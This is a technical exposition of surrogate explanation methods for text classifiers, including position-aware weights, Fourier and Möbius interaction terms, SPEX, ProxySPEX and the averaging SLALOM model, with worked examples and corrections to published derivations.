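Slot weights help when a classifier responds to absolute position. If it gives the opening words of a review more influence than later ones, the position-aware surrogate can represent that directly. If it relies on a verdict at the end, counting slots from the end would make more sense, because the last words of a 50-word review and a 300-word review would then share a slot. Neither numbering works when the verdict is in the middle of reviews of different lengths.

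Deletion tests raise the same problem. Deleting a word shifts every later word, so a surrogate that weights words by their current position must look up a new weight for each of them. A local surrogate can avoid this by tying each weight to a word's position in the original review. It then needs only one weight per word occurrence and can weight two occurrences of "good" differently, but it makes no prediction for a reordered review.

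### The cost in data

Position-specific weights need far more data than bag-of-tokens weights because each text has only one token in each slot. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 tokens in a set of 5,000 reviews, each 200 words long. About 900 reviews contain the word, and all of them help to estimate its bag-of-tokens weight, but only about five have it in any given slot.

Leemann and colleagues used a vocabulary of only ten words and fitted 300 weights to 10,000 texts, but they report that ordinary least squares was still numerically unstable. Two properties of their data would explain this.

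- Long texts are rare. About 500 of the 10,000 texts reach slot 20, and one or two reach slot 25. Slots 26 to 30 account for 50 of the 300 weights, and the sample probably contains no text long enough to estimate any of them.
- Some weights are not unique. Nearly every text has at least five words, so the first slots are always filled. Adding 1 to all ten weights of slot 1 and subtracting 1 from all ten weights of slot 2 leaves the predictions unchanged.

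Leemann and colleagues therefore used LASSO, with a penalty constant of 0.01 on the weights. This sounds negligible but falls heavily on rare pairs. Under the usual software convention, where the loss is half the mean squared error, LASSO leaves a weight at zero unless the word's effect in that slot is larger than roughly

0.01 / (share of texts with that word in that slot)

"Perfect" appears in slot 1 in 5% of the texts, so the threshold there is 0.2, and a true effect of 1.5 would shrink to about 1.3. In slot 19, which only a tenth of the texts reach, the word appears in 0.5% of them, so the threshold is 2.0 and the same effect would shrink to zero. This may be why the position-aware surrogate has a higher measured error than the bag-of-tokens one, even though it contains the bag-of-tokens model as a special case.

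A different penalty would suit the problem better. One could write each weight as a shared part plus a correction for the slot,

wᵢ(t) = w(t) + dᵢ(t)

and penalize only the corrections. Pairs with little data would then fall back on the token's shared weight instead of on zero, and a very strong penalty would turn the model into the bag-of-tokens surrogate. Another option is to use a few broad zones, such as the first, middle and last third of a text. Both reduce the amount of data needed, but neither lets the surrogate represent relative order.

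### Sequences in which slots have a fixed meaning

Position-specific weights can suit biological sequences much better than text. DNA is written with four letters, and researchers can cut sequences so that position 80 is always the same distance from the start of a gene. For related proteins, they can line up the corresponding parts and fill the gaps with a placeholder. A weight for one letter at one position then has a stable interpretation, because the position refers to the same place in every sequence.

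The data requirements are also modest. A sequence of 200 DNA letters needs 800 weights, one for each of the four letters at each position, before redundant ones are removed. In 10,000 copies of one sequence, where each letter has a 10% chance of being replaced with a random different one, each of the three possible replacements occurs at each position about 330 times. Replacing a letter doesn't move the others or change the sequence's length, so the averaging in an attention head doesn't prevent an exact sum.

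Letters can still depend on one another. Suppose a network's output is 1 when a particular site of six letters is intact and 0 otherwise. If each letter stays unchanged with probability p, the highest R² for a position-aware surrogate is

R² = 6p⁵(1 − p) / (1 − p⁶)

| Letters replaced | Highest R² |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.10 |

An additive surrogate can therefore describe small changes to one sequence well, even when the network responds only if all six letters are present. But it cannot recognize the same site one position later, and inserting a single letter shifts everything after it, just as "overall" shifted the words above. The surrogate's success depends on sequences staying aligned and few letters changing, conditions that ordinary text classification does not provide. Many DNA networks also differ from text classifiers because they use convolutions (filters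 that slide along the sequence) and predict a measured activity instead of a class, so a good additive fit to one of them would be little evidence about a transformer classifier.

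## Words that change each other's effect

"Not" can reverse the effect of the word after it, even when no word changes position. Masking isolates this kind of dependence because it leaves the text's length and word order unchanged.

### Terms for single words, pairs and larger sets

Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", where masking "never" changes the classifier's score from positive to negative. They do not report scores for the other masks, so the scores below are illustrative. All words except "never" and "fails" stay visible throughout.

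| "never" | "fails" | Score | Closest additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0 | −1.25 |
| visible | hidden | −1 | 0.25 |
| hidden | visible | −2 | −0.75 |
| visible | visible | 2 | 0.75 |

Revealing "fails" lowers the score by 2 when "never" is hidden and raises it by 3 when "never" is visible. The difference, 5, is the interaction between the two words:

interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither) = 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5

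*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) extends this definition to larger sets. The interaction of three words is the change in a pair's interaction when the third word becomes visible. The interaction of four words is the change in a three-word interaction when the fourth becomes visible, and so on.

There are two common ways to write the scores as a sum of terms. The Möbius form uses a variable x that is 1 for a visible word and 0 for a hidden one:

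f = 0 − 1·x(never) − 2·x(fails) + 5·x(never)·x(fails)

Each coefficient is what a set of words adds beyond its smaller subsets, starting from the text with both words hidden. The Fourier form, which also gives the R² ceiling for additive surrogates, uses a variable z that is +1 for a visible word and −1 for a hidden one. To get a coefficient, one multiplies each score by the z's of the words in the set and averages over the four masks. For "never" this is (0 − 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 0.75, and the full result is

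f = −0.25 + 0.75·z(never) + 0.25·z(fails) + 1.25·z(never)·z(fails)

Both forms reproduce all four scores exactly, but the coefficient of "fails" is −2 in the Möbius form and +0.25 in the Fourier form. The Möbius coefficient is the effect of "fails" when "never" is hidden. The Fourier coefficient is half the average effect of "fails", which is 0.5 because the effect is −2 when "never" is hidden and 3 when it is visible. In a longer text, the Fourier coefficient of a pair is a quarter of the pair's average interaction over all ways of masking the other words.

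The Fourier form is better for building surrogates. Kang and colleagues show that, under uniform masking, dropping all Fourier terms above a chosen order leaves the best possible fit of that order. Dropping the pair term from the Möbius form would leave a sum that predicts −3 for the full sentence, when the score is 2. Small errors in the scores also affect the Fourier form less, because each Fourier coefficient averages over all the masks, while a Möbius coefficient for ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores without dividing.

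Other interaction scores exist, and no standard set of rules singles one out. For single words, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four rules. The scores must be linear in the classifier's output, treat interchangeable words alike, give 0 to a word with no effect, and add up to the difference between the full and the empty text. Tsai and colleagues explain that many interaction scores satisfy the corresponding rules for sets of words. They get a unique score, Faith-Shap, by also requiring the scores to be the best weighted fit up to a chosen order. The size of a published interaction therefore depends on which score the researchers used and, for some scores, on the highest order they allowed.

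### Negation, emphasis and redundancy

The next table compares three common patterns, again with illustrative scores. The last column gives the highest R² an additive surrogate can reach on the four masks.

| Pattern | Words | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | never, fails | 0 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Emphasis | very, good | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.96 |
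| Redundancy | superb, excellent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.85 |

Negation is by far the worst case for additive surrogates. The best additive fit for "never fails" gives "never" a weight of 1.5 and "fails" a weight of 0.5, so a reader would take "fails" for praise. With only two words, these weights are also the Shapley values. Kang and colleagues report the same pattern for methods that score single words, which credit both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment. The weights are correct averages, but they imply that masking "never" would lower the score by 1.5, when it lowers it by 4.

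A global surrogate has the opposite problem because it gives "fails" one weight for all reviews. This weight is probably negative, since most reviewers use the word as criticism. A negative weight is right for most reviews that contain "fails" but wrong for those that contain "never fails".

Words that add emphasis cause little error in a local surrogate. For "very good", the best additive fit gives "very" a weight of 0.5 and "good" a weight of 2.5, and is off by only 0.25 on each mask. But in "very bad", "very" should lower the score. A global surrogate fitted to equal numbers of both phrases would therefore give "very" a weight of about 0 and miss its effect in both.

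When two positive words are redundant, the second adds less to the score than the first. The best sum gives "superb" and "excellent" 1.25 each, so it predicts that hiding one of them lowers the score by 1.25. The actual drop is 0.5, because the other word alone still produces most of the positive score. The earlier BERT scores include an extreme case, where repeating "perfect" adds nothing.

Redundancy and negation can both produce a negative interaction, so telling them apart also requires the single-word terms. "Superb" and "excellent" interact negatively because they are redundant, and "not" and "good" do so if "good" scores 2, "not" scores 0 and "not good" scores −2.

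Three words can have an interaction beyond those between their pairs. Suppose "very good" scores 3, "not very good" scores −1.5, and any text without "good" scores 0. The interaction between "not" and "good" is −4 when "very" is hidden and −1.5 − 3 = −4.5 when it is visible. The three-word interaction is the difference, −0.5.

### How SPEX finds terms in long texts

A review of 300 words has 44,850 pairs of words and about 4.5 million sets of three. Methods that estimate every possible interaction become impractical at around 20 words. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, avoids this by assuming that only a few Fourier terms are large.

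1. SPEX gives each word a random label of eight bits. The labels define 256 masks, and a Fourier transform of the classifier's outputs on these masks sorts all the text's terms into 256 bins. The term for a set of words goes into the bin whose number is the bitwise sum (XOR) of their labels. Only the total in each bin is visible, but if few terms are large, most of them will be the only large term in their bin.
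2. SPEX runs the same masks again after flipping a fixed group of words, so that visible words become hidden and hidden ones visible. This reverses the sign of a term if the group contains an odd number of the term's words. Comparing the signs before and after the flip therefore gives one bit of information about which words the term contains.
3. Flipping every word separately would identify the term but would take 300 rounds for 300 words. SPEX chooses the groups with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communication, and needs only 45. The decoder starts from a message of all zeros, one for each word, and treats the words in the term as errors to find. It can correct five errors in total, so a two-word term leaves room for three misread signs.
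4. SPEX subtracts each term it has found from the bins that contain it, which may leave a single large term in a bin that previously had two. It repeats the search until it finds no more terms.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of labels. If a text has 100 large terms, each has about a 68% chance of being alone in its bin under any one set of labels, and about a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three. Subtraction then helps with the rest. If a text had thousands of large terms, almost every bin would contain several and the method would fail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this as the method's main limitation.

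The number of calls SPEX makes to the classifier grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. With 256 bins, it makes 35,328 calls for a 300-word review and 43,008 for a 1,000-word one. With 16 bins, it makes only 2,208 calls for the 300-word review, but it can separate far fewer terms. For texts of up to 14 words, running every possible mask takes fewer calls than SPEX with 256 bins.

### How ProxySPEX reads terms off decision trees

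ProxySPEX, from Butler and colleagues, replaces the special masks with random ones. It runs the classifier on these masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees fitted one after another, each to the errors the previous ones left. Each split depends on whether a particular word is visible, so a path through a tree can represent a combination of words.

The Fourier terms of a tree follow exactly from its splits. Take a tree that reproduces the scores for "never fails" and splits on "never" first. In the branch where "never" is hidden, the scores are 0 and −2, so the constant is −1 and the coefficient of "fails" is −1. In the other branch the scores are −1 and 2, which gives a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of 1.5. Averaging the two branches gives the terms without "never":

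constant = (−1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.25 and F(fails) = (−1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25

Half the difference between the branches gives the terms with "never":

F(never) = (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and F(never, fails) = (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25

These are the same four coefficients as before. ProxySPEX applies this step from the leaves of each tree up to the root, adds the results across trees, and keeps only the largest terms. It can then use regression to refit those terms' coefficients to the classifier's outputs.

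Butler and colleagues test ProxySPEX with α · n · log₂(n) calls for a text of n words, where α ranges from 2 to 8.

| Words | Possible pairs | SPEX calls (256 bins) | ProxySPEX calls (α = 2 to 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 31,488 | 1,300 to 5,300 |
| 300 | 44,850 | 35,328 | 4,900 to 19,700 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 39,168 | 9,000 to 35,900 |

Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX reaches the same fidelity as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. It is only about three times faster for a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, partly because fitting the trees also takes time. The reduction in calls may also shrink for longer texts. With α fixed, the number of calls ProxySPEX makes grows slightly faster than the text's length. At 1,000 words and α = 8, it would make about 80,000 calls, almost twice as many as SPEX makes with 256 bins.

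A tree also splits on one word at a time, so it finds an interacting pair easily only if at least one of the words has an effect of its own. Butler and colleagues found that the trees performed poorly in a simulation where the function had ten random five-word terms and no smaller ones. No single split reduces the error for such a function, so there is nothing to guide the first splits.

### The structure of the large terms

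These methods seem to work better on real classifiers than in that simulation. Butler and colleagues found that they could remove all but the largest 200 or so terms from a fitted surrogate without reducing its fidelity, both for sentiment in film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for matching images to captions. This is fewer than the number of words in each review, so many words have no large term of any order. However, the surrogate did not match the classifier perfectly even before they removed the smaller terms.

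They also checked whether the subsets of a large interaction tend to have large terms too. For each of the k largest terms, they removed one word at a time and calculated the share of the resulting smaller sets that were also among the k largest. This share averaged above 80% for every k they tried. If "never fails" is a large term, for example, the terms for "never" and "fails" are usually large too. The result comes from 20 samples of sentiment and image captioning, and they ran SPEX until its R² was above 0.9 before calculating the share.

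The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because single-word terms raise the average. Removing the word from a single-word term leaves the constant, which is normally among the largest terms, so a purely additive classifier would score 100%. If the 100 largest terms were the constant, 69 single words and 30 pairs, and each pair had only one of its two words on the list, the share would still be 85%. Reporting the share separately for pairs and larger sets would be more informative.

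Butler and colleagues report that nearly 100% of the largest terms can be built up one word at a time, with every intermediate set also among the largest. Nearly every large pair must therefore include at least one word with a large term of its own, so pure exclusive-or patterns are rare among the largest terms.

Some of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier form itself. An output that requires three particular words has equally large Fourier terms of every order, as the calculation of the ceiling showed, so its hierarchy is perfect even though no word has any effect unless the other two are present. In the Möbius form, the same function has only one term, for the triple.

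Almost every large interaction includes at least one word that also has a large first-order term. Because of this hierarchy, an additive surrogate usually identifies the right part of the text. Its weights can be misleading, though, because each one is an average over all the ways of masking the other words. As "fails" shows, this average can have the opposite sign to the word's effect on its own.

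### How badly single-word scores can do

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, derive lower bounds for the error of any set of single-feature scores. Their subject is classifiers whose output is a sum of scores by design, but the bounds also apply to an additive surrogate without an offset. For a set S of deleted words, they define the deletion error as

| f(full text) − f(text without S) − sum of the scores in S |

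and add it up over all 2ᵈ possible sets for a text of d words.

One test function in You et al. returns 1 if all d words are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting one word lowers the output by 1, and so does deleting five, so no single-word scores can add up to the right change for every set of deleted words. You et al. calculated the smallest possible total error for up to 20 words, fitted an exponential curve to the results, and conjectured that the error grows exponentially with d.

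A direct calculation confirms the conjecture for this function. Because the words are interchangeable, giving them all the same score is as good as any other choice. When the number of words d is even, the best score is 2/d and the smallest total error is C(d, d/2) − 1, where C(d, d/2) is the number of ways to choose half the words.

| Words | Possible deletions | Smallest total error | Average per deletion |
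|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially with length because the number of possible deletions does, while the average error stays about the same and eventually falls. The growth also depends on the surrogate having no offset. With an offset, a surrogate could always predict a drop of 1, which would be wrong only when nothing had been deleted, so its total error would be 1 at any length.

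You and colleagues reach a similar result for insertion, which adds words to an empty text. The test function counts how many of two overlapping groups of words are complete, and the smallest total error again appears to grow exponentially. But with 18 words, giving every word a score of zero produces a total error of 128 over 262,144 possible sets, an average of less than 0.0005 per set. These bounds therefore don't support their conclusion that single-feature models are fundamentally unable to handle inputs with many features.

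A surrogate can have an average error this small even when its scores are all zero and so contain no information about the classifier. The R² ceiling shows this weakness, because it falls towards zero as the number of required words grows.

Scoring groups of words removes the problem. You et al. prove that if a function is a sum of m products of features, scores for at most m groups give zero insertion and deletion error. The insertion test counts a group's score once all the group's words are present, and the deletion test counts it once any of them is missing. This is equivalent to using the Möbius form, which can express any classifier's outputs on masked copies of a text. But an arbitrary classifier may need up to 2ⁿ groups for a text of n words, so the theorem is only useful when a few groups are enough.

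### Fidelity against readability

On short reviews, pairs of words account for most of the variance that single words miss. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues report an average R² of 0.84 for a fit with single words only, 0.96 with pairs added, 0.99 with sets of three and 1.00 with sets of four. For a 12-word review, adding pairs to the 12 single words takes 66 more coefficients, and adding sets of three and four takes another 715 (220 and 495). A single word accounts for about 7% of the variance on average, and a pair for about 0.2%.

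Keeping only the large terms can still leave a list too long to read. The surrogates that SPEX fitted to reviews of 8 to 15 words had 370 terms on average. Those for reviews of 256 to 511 words had about 100, but they fit less closely and probably miss many small terms. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both list the difficulty of reading interactions as a limitation of their methods.

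A few large interactions can still be easier to understand than single-word scores. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model incorrectly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true or false that one should not pull the lever. Shapley values attributed the error mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar wording of the original puzzle.

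Using larger units, such as sentences, also helps. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-sentence interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences annotators had marked as necessary. This result can be reported in one line, even though there are 341,376 possible sets of three sentences.

One could also build the classifier itself from readable groups of tokens, with some loss of accuracy. You et al. run BERT on up to 20 groups, each with a fifth of the text's tokens, and add up the weighted outputs. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the error rate was 36.6%, compared with 31.8% for ordinary BERT. The sum equals the classifier's output by construction, but each term is the output of a full BERT on dozens of tokens, and the words within a group can still interact in ways the explanation doesn't show.

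A surrogate with interactions is the better choice for prediction whenever the extra classifier calls are feasible, since the number of terms doesn't matter there. For a reader, a reasonable compromise is to show the single-word weights and only the few largest pairs, which would reveal a case like "never fails". This works less well when one simple rule makes all the words interact. If a classifier averages the values of the words that remain after a deletion, deleting any word changes the divisor for all the others. A 300-word review could then have small interactions among all 44,850 pairs, even though two numbers per word, a value and an attention weight, would describe the classifier completely.

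## A surrogate that averages instead of adding

Leemann and colleagues propose the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM) for classifiers that average the values of their words. SLALOM predicts log-odds as a weighted average, despite the word "additive" in its name.

### Values and importances

SLALOM gives every token t a value v(t) and an importance s(t). Its prediction for a text of n tokens is

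F(t₁, …, tₙ) = α₁v(t₁) + α₂v(t₂) + … + αₙv(tₙ)

αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / [ exp(s(t₁)) + … + exp(s(tₙ)) ]

When a text has only one token, α = 1, so the token's value is the log-odds it produces alone. Its importance matters only when there are other tokens, because it sets the token's share of the average.

Adding the same number to every importance leaves each α unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. To make the importances unique, Leemann and colleagues require them to sum to a fixed constant over the vocabulary, usually 0 or 1. SLALOM needs no offset, because adding b to every value already adds b to every prediction. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens, SLALOM therefore has 2|V| − 1 free parameters. For the ten-word vocabulary of the synthetic texts, it has 19, compared with the position-aware surrogate's 300 weights.

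As an example, take a vocabulary of three words.

| Word | Value v | Importance s | exp(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −1.4 | 0 | 1 |
| superb | 2.8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| film | 0.7 | −0.69 | 0.5 |

The importances sum to 0, as the constraint requires. In "slow superb film" the exponentials sum to 3.5, so the weights are 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7, and the log-odds are −0.4 + 1.6 + 0.1 = 1.3. Deleting "superb" leaves exponentials of 1 and 0.5, so the weights of "slow" and "film" rise to 2/3 and 1/3, and the log-odds fall to −0.7. The drop of 2.0 is larger than the 1.6 that "superb" contributed to the average, because the remaining words now have larger weights.

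Deleting "film" instead raises the log-odds from 1.3 to 1.4. The word is mildly positive alone, but its value is below the average of the text, so it pulls the average down. In general, deleting a token lowers the output by

F(with token i) − F(without token i) = αᵢ(vᵢ − F) / (1 − αᵢ)

where F on the right is the output of the full text. The effect of a word thus depends on the rest of the text through both αᵢ and F.

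For more than two classes, Leemann and colleagues still give each token one importance, but a separate value for each class. Each token's values sum to 0 across the classes.

### A transformer that computes a SLALOM

Any SLALOM corresponds to a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Leemann and colleagues prove this by choosing the weights. Their printed matrices contain two slips, which the following version corrects.

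1. The embedding of each token holds s in its first coordinate, v in its second and 0 in its third.
2. Every token has the same query, and each token's key is a copy of its embedding. With a suitable constant in the query, the raw score of a token is exactly s, whichever slot asks for it. (The printed version swaps the query and key maps. All tokens would then get equal weight.)
3. The value map moves v to the third coordinate, where the head returns the weighted average. (The printed matrix leaves v in the second coordinate. There the network would add the value of the token in the answer slot to the average.)
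4. The feed-forward block passes the vector on unchanged. The classification head uses the third coordinate as the logit of class 1 and 0 as the logit of class 0.

Extra heads and layers can contribute zero. The construction omits positional embeddings, which a network could set to zero, and layer normalization, which would rescale the result.

BERT's CLS token takes a share of the average, so the construction is no longer exact, but the error is small if CLS has a low enough raw score. With a raw score 6.9 below that of an ordinary word, CLS gets 0.1% of the weight even in a one-word text. The earlier construction for approximate addition gave CLS nearly all the weight. A BERT-style head with a CLS token can therefore approximate either an average or a sum, depending on the weights it learns in training.

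Leemann and colleagues call the existence of such weights "learnability", but the proof does not involve training. For that they rely on an experiment.

### Recovering the parameters from queries

If a classifier is exactly a SLALOM, 2|V| − 1 runs are enough to find all its parameters. The first |V| runs use one-token texts and return the values. The other |V| − 1 runs pair each remaining token with a reference token. For a pair of tokens a and r with different values, the share of a in the average is

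g = [ F(a, r) − v(r) ] / [ v(a) − v(r) ]

and the difference in importance follows from it:

s(a) − s(r) = log [ g / (1 − g) ]

In the example above, "slow superb" has log-odds of 1.4. With "slow" as the reference, the share of "superb" is (1.4 + 1.4)/(2.8 + 1.4) = 2/3, so its importance is higher by log 2, or 0.69. The pair "slow film" scores −0.7, which gives "film" a share of 1/3 and an importance lower by 0.69. The constraint that the importances sum to 0 then fixes all three, after five runs. (The published proof has the sign of the difference reversed, and another sign error where it applies the constraint. Correcting both leaves the result intact.)

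If a token has the same value as the reference, g is 0/0, so the token must be paired with one that has a different value. If every token has the same value, the output is constant and the importances can't be determined from it. The proof excludes this case.

The four-layer BERT from the additivity test provides a small check of SLALOM. BERT scores "perfect" at 2.5, "worst" at −2.6 and the mixed text at 0.0, so "perfect" has a share of 0.51 and the two importances are nearly equal. Only the two repeated texts test SLALOM, because its importances can be chosen to fit any mixed score between −2.6 and 2.5. Its predictions for the repeated texts are within 0.1 of BERT's scores.

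Leemann and colleagues do not use this recipe in practice because it is numerically unstable. The formula for g divides by the difference between two values, and that difference may be small. Suppose two words have values of 1.0 and 1.2 and equal importances, so the pair should score 1.1. If the classifier returns 1.15 instead, the word with the higher value appears to get three times as much attention as the other. If it returns 1.2, that word's computed importance is infinite, and above 1.2 the logarithm is undefined. Real classifiers are not exact SLALOMs and can easily return such scores. The recipe also has exactly as many runs as unknowns, so errors cannot average out, and an error in the reference token's value affects every importance computed from it.

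### Two ways to fit SLALOM

For real classifiers, Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to many more outputs than it has parameters. They offer two routines, each explaining one text at a time.

SLALOM-eff is designed for speed. It draws random pairs from the distinct tokens of the text, 5,000 by default, and runs the classifier on each pair. It then uses stochastic gradient descent to adjust all the values and importances, reducing the squared error on these pairs. In the paper's timing test, SLALOM-eff with 5,000 samples took 2.0 seconds per explanation, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for Kernel SHAP.

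Reviews in the experiments averaged 200 tokens, and the exact recipe would need up to 399 runs for a review of that length. SLALOM may need far fewer than 5,000 samples to rank the words. In a deletion test, it reached an AOPC of 0.924 with 500 samples and 0.939 with 5,000. AOPC depends only on the ranking, so these results do not show that 500 samples are also enough to determine the sizes of the scores.

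SLALOM-fidel is built for accuracy on lightly edited texts. It makes copies of the text with up to five random tokens deleted from each, runs the classifier on the copies, and then alternates between two steps.

- With the importances fixed, every α is known and the prediction is linear in the values. Ordinary least squares finds the best values.
- With the values fixed, the routine multiplies the equation for each copy by the sum of its exponentials. This gives Σ exp(s(tᵢ)) · (v(tᵢ) − f) = 0, where f is the classifier's output. The equation is linear in exp(s), so least squares applies again. Constraints keep the exponentials from being negative or all zero.

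Finally, the routine shifts the importances so that their mean is 0. This took 3.8 seconds with 5,000 samples.

The second step minimizes a slightly different error from the first. Multiplying by the sum of the exponentials gives more weight to copies where that sum is large, so a step can in principle make the actual predictions worse. With at most five deletions from a long review, the sums are usually similar, so the distortion should be small.

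A more serious problem is that light deletions hardly separate a word's value from its importance. If a word occurs once in a review, doubling its exp(s) and halving the gap between its value and the full review's output F changes neither the score of the full review nor the score without that word. The original and altered parameters give different scores only for copies that keep the word and lose others, and in a 200-word review with fairly even weights the difference is tiny. SLALOM-fidel can therefore predict the effects of deletions well while its separate values and importances remain uncertain.

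Pairs separate values from importances much better because each word makes up half the text. However, the values and importances then describe how the classifier treats two-word texts, and it may treat the same words differently in a review. Values from SLALOM-eff have a higher rank correlation with Naive Bayes weights than values from SLALOM-fidel on all three architectures (0.62 and 0.48 for BERT). We would expect this if light deletions leave the values uncertain, although the Naive Bayes weights come from the labels and not from the classifier.

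### Recovery from trained networks

To test whether transformers can learn a SLALOM through training, Leemann and colleagues generated data from one. They took 200 tokens from film reviews and set each token's value to twice its Naive Bayes-style score. Each token's importance increased with its value, with added random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.5. Texts had between 1 and 30 tokens, with every length and every token equally likely, and the researchers drew the labels at random according to the resulting log-odds. They trained DistilBERT, BERT and GPT-2 networks with 1, 2, 6 and 12 layers on these texts, then fitted SLALOM to their outputs.

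The mean squared error between true and recovered parameters ranged from 0.0009 to 0.017, depending on the network. Even the largest value means a typical error of only 0.13, which is small compared with the noise of 0.5 in the importances alone. Training can therefore produce weights that behave like a SLALOM, at least on this kind of data.

The reported errors in the log-odds are below 0.0002 for all twelve networks and below 0.00001 for four of them. These are harder to interpret, because random labels limit how accurately anyone can estimate log-odds. With 400,000 labels and 399 free parameters, an unbiased estimate should have a mean squared error of at least 0.004. Some runs used a smaller vocabulary, but even with ten words the minimum would be about 0.0002. A smaller error is possible if the true log-odds barely vary, but it is then easy to achieve. Comparing the errors with the variance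 of the true log-odds would show whether this is the case.

This experiment also cannot be compared fairly with the one in which transformers failed to learn a sum, so the two do not yet show that averages are easier for transformers to learn than sums. The networks here were trained on 400,000 texts (counting repeats), compared with 25,000 in the additive experiment. About one text in 30 here also consists of a single token, which reveals that token's value directly, while the additive data contained practically no texts of one or two words. A fair comparison would train the same networks on an additive relation with equally many texts and the same spread of lengths.

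### From two scores to one

Keeping the two scores separate can help find weaknesses in a classifier. In a case study, Leemann and colleagues computed SLALOM scores for about 1,200 tokens from 15 film reviews and looked only at those with an importance above 2. Several of these tokens, including "somehow", "probably", "however" and "surprised", had strongly negative values even though they are not obviously critical. Four small edits, which included adding some of these words, changed BERT's classification of one review from positive to negative while leaving its content essentially the same. This is a single handmade example, but it shows that scores fitted to short texts can identify words that matter in a full review.

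Many users want only one score per token, for instance to rank the words. Leemann and colleagues derive one by giving each token a multiplier λ that is 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent:

F(λ) = Σ λᵢ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ / Σ λᵢ exp(sᵢ)

The derivative with respect to λᵢ, with all tokens present, is αᵢ(vᵢ − F). Since αᵢ is exp(sᵢ) divided by a total that is the same for every token in the text, the correct score is proportional to

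exp(sᵢ) · (vᵢ − F)

The appendix derives this result correctly but drops F, the output for the whole text, in the last line, so the published "linearized" score is exp(sᵢ) · vᵢ. The published and correct scores generally rank tokens alike only when F is close to zero.

For "slow superb film", where F is 1.3, even the signs differ.

| Word | Published score, exp(s) · v | Correct score, exp(s) · (v − F) | Drop in log-odds on deletion |
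|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| slow | −1.4 | −2.7 | −1.08 |
| film | 0.35 | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The published score for "film" is positive, but deleting the word raises the log-odds. The same is true of every word in a positive text whose value lies between 0 and F. For example, in a review with log-odds of 3, a word that scores 2 on its own has a positive published score even though it lowers the average.

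The order can change among clearly positive words too. Suppose F is 2, one word has value 3 and exp(s) 2, and another has value 5 and exp(s) 1. The published scores are 6 and 5, so the first word ranks higher. The correct scores are 2 and 3, which reverses the order.

The analysis of a one-layer attention classifier by Lopardo and colleagues helps to explain when each score is appropriate. Their formula for the gradient contains the attention weight times the difference between a token's value and the weighted average, as in the correct derivative. Their formula for LIME, which replaces words with an unknown-word token, has no such difference. For long texts of distinct words, LIME's coefficient is approximately

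1.5 · (αv of the word − αv of the placeholder)

averaged over the heads. If the placeholder's term is near zero, LIME ranks words by αv, which is the published SLALOM score up to a constant. The published score therefore fits masking with a neutral placeholder. SLALOM's own definition deletes tokens, and for deletion F has to stay in the formula.

### What an average cannot express

SLALOM gives all orderings of a text the same score, so its error on reordered texts can't be lower than the minimum for a bag-of-tokens surrogate.

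The surrogate's output also always lies between the smallest and largest word values in the text. Two words that are negative alone therefore can't be positive together, as in "never fails". This limit also makes emphasis a problem. If "good" scores 2 alone and "very" scores 0, no importances can give "very good" a score of 3.

Because SLALOM averages token values, evidence also cannot accumulate. Three different words that each score 1 alone score 1 together, where a sum would give 3. To give a review log-odds of 5, SLALOM must assign at least one of its tokens a value of 5 or more. If no word in the review scores that high alone, SLALOM-fidel can still fit the review by inflating some values, but those values no longer match the classifier's outputs for single words. Running the classifier on a few one-word texts would reveal the mismatch.

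SLALOM gives a text that repeats one word the same score at any length, and writing any text twice leaves its score unchanged. This is an advantage for modeling the BERT and GPT-2 classifiers with flat curves, but no choice of parameters lets SLALOM reproduce a classifier that responds to the number of copies.

These restrictions matter less for small edits to a long text, where an average behaves almost like a sum. In a long review that contains "very good", the word "very" can raise the score if its fitted value is above the review's average. But its effect would be nearly the same without "good", so the surrogate still can't capture the interaction between the two words.

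SLALOM could overcome some of these limits if it included a fixed special token in every text, with its own value and importance. This would add only two parameters. Repeated words could then raise the score gradually towards a ceiling, as they can in a network with CLS. If the special token had a very high importance, the model would approach a bag-of-tokens sum. It could therefore represent both averages and sums, and fitting it to the classifier's outputs would determine which it used. It would still ignore word order and could not reverse the effect of a word after "not".

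Leemann and colleagues advise against using SLALOM for models that have learned a linear relation, and recommend it only for models with attention-like behaviour. SLALOM still produced good rankings for a feed-forward network without attention, with an AOPC of 0.96 in a deletion test, compared with 0.95 for LIME and 0.80 for SHAP. This result does not contradict their advice, because AOPC does not depend on the sizes of the scores.

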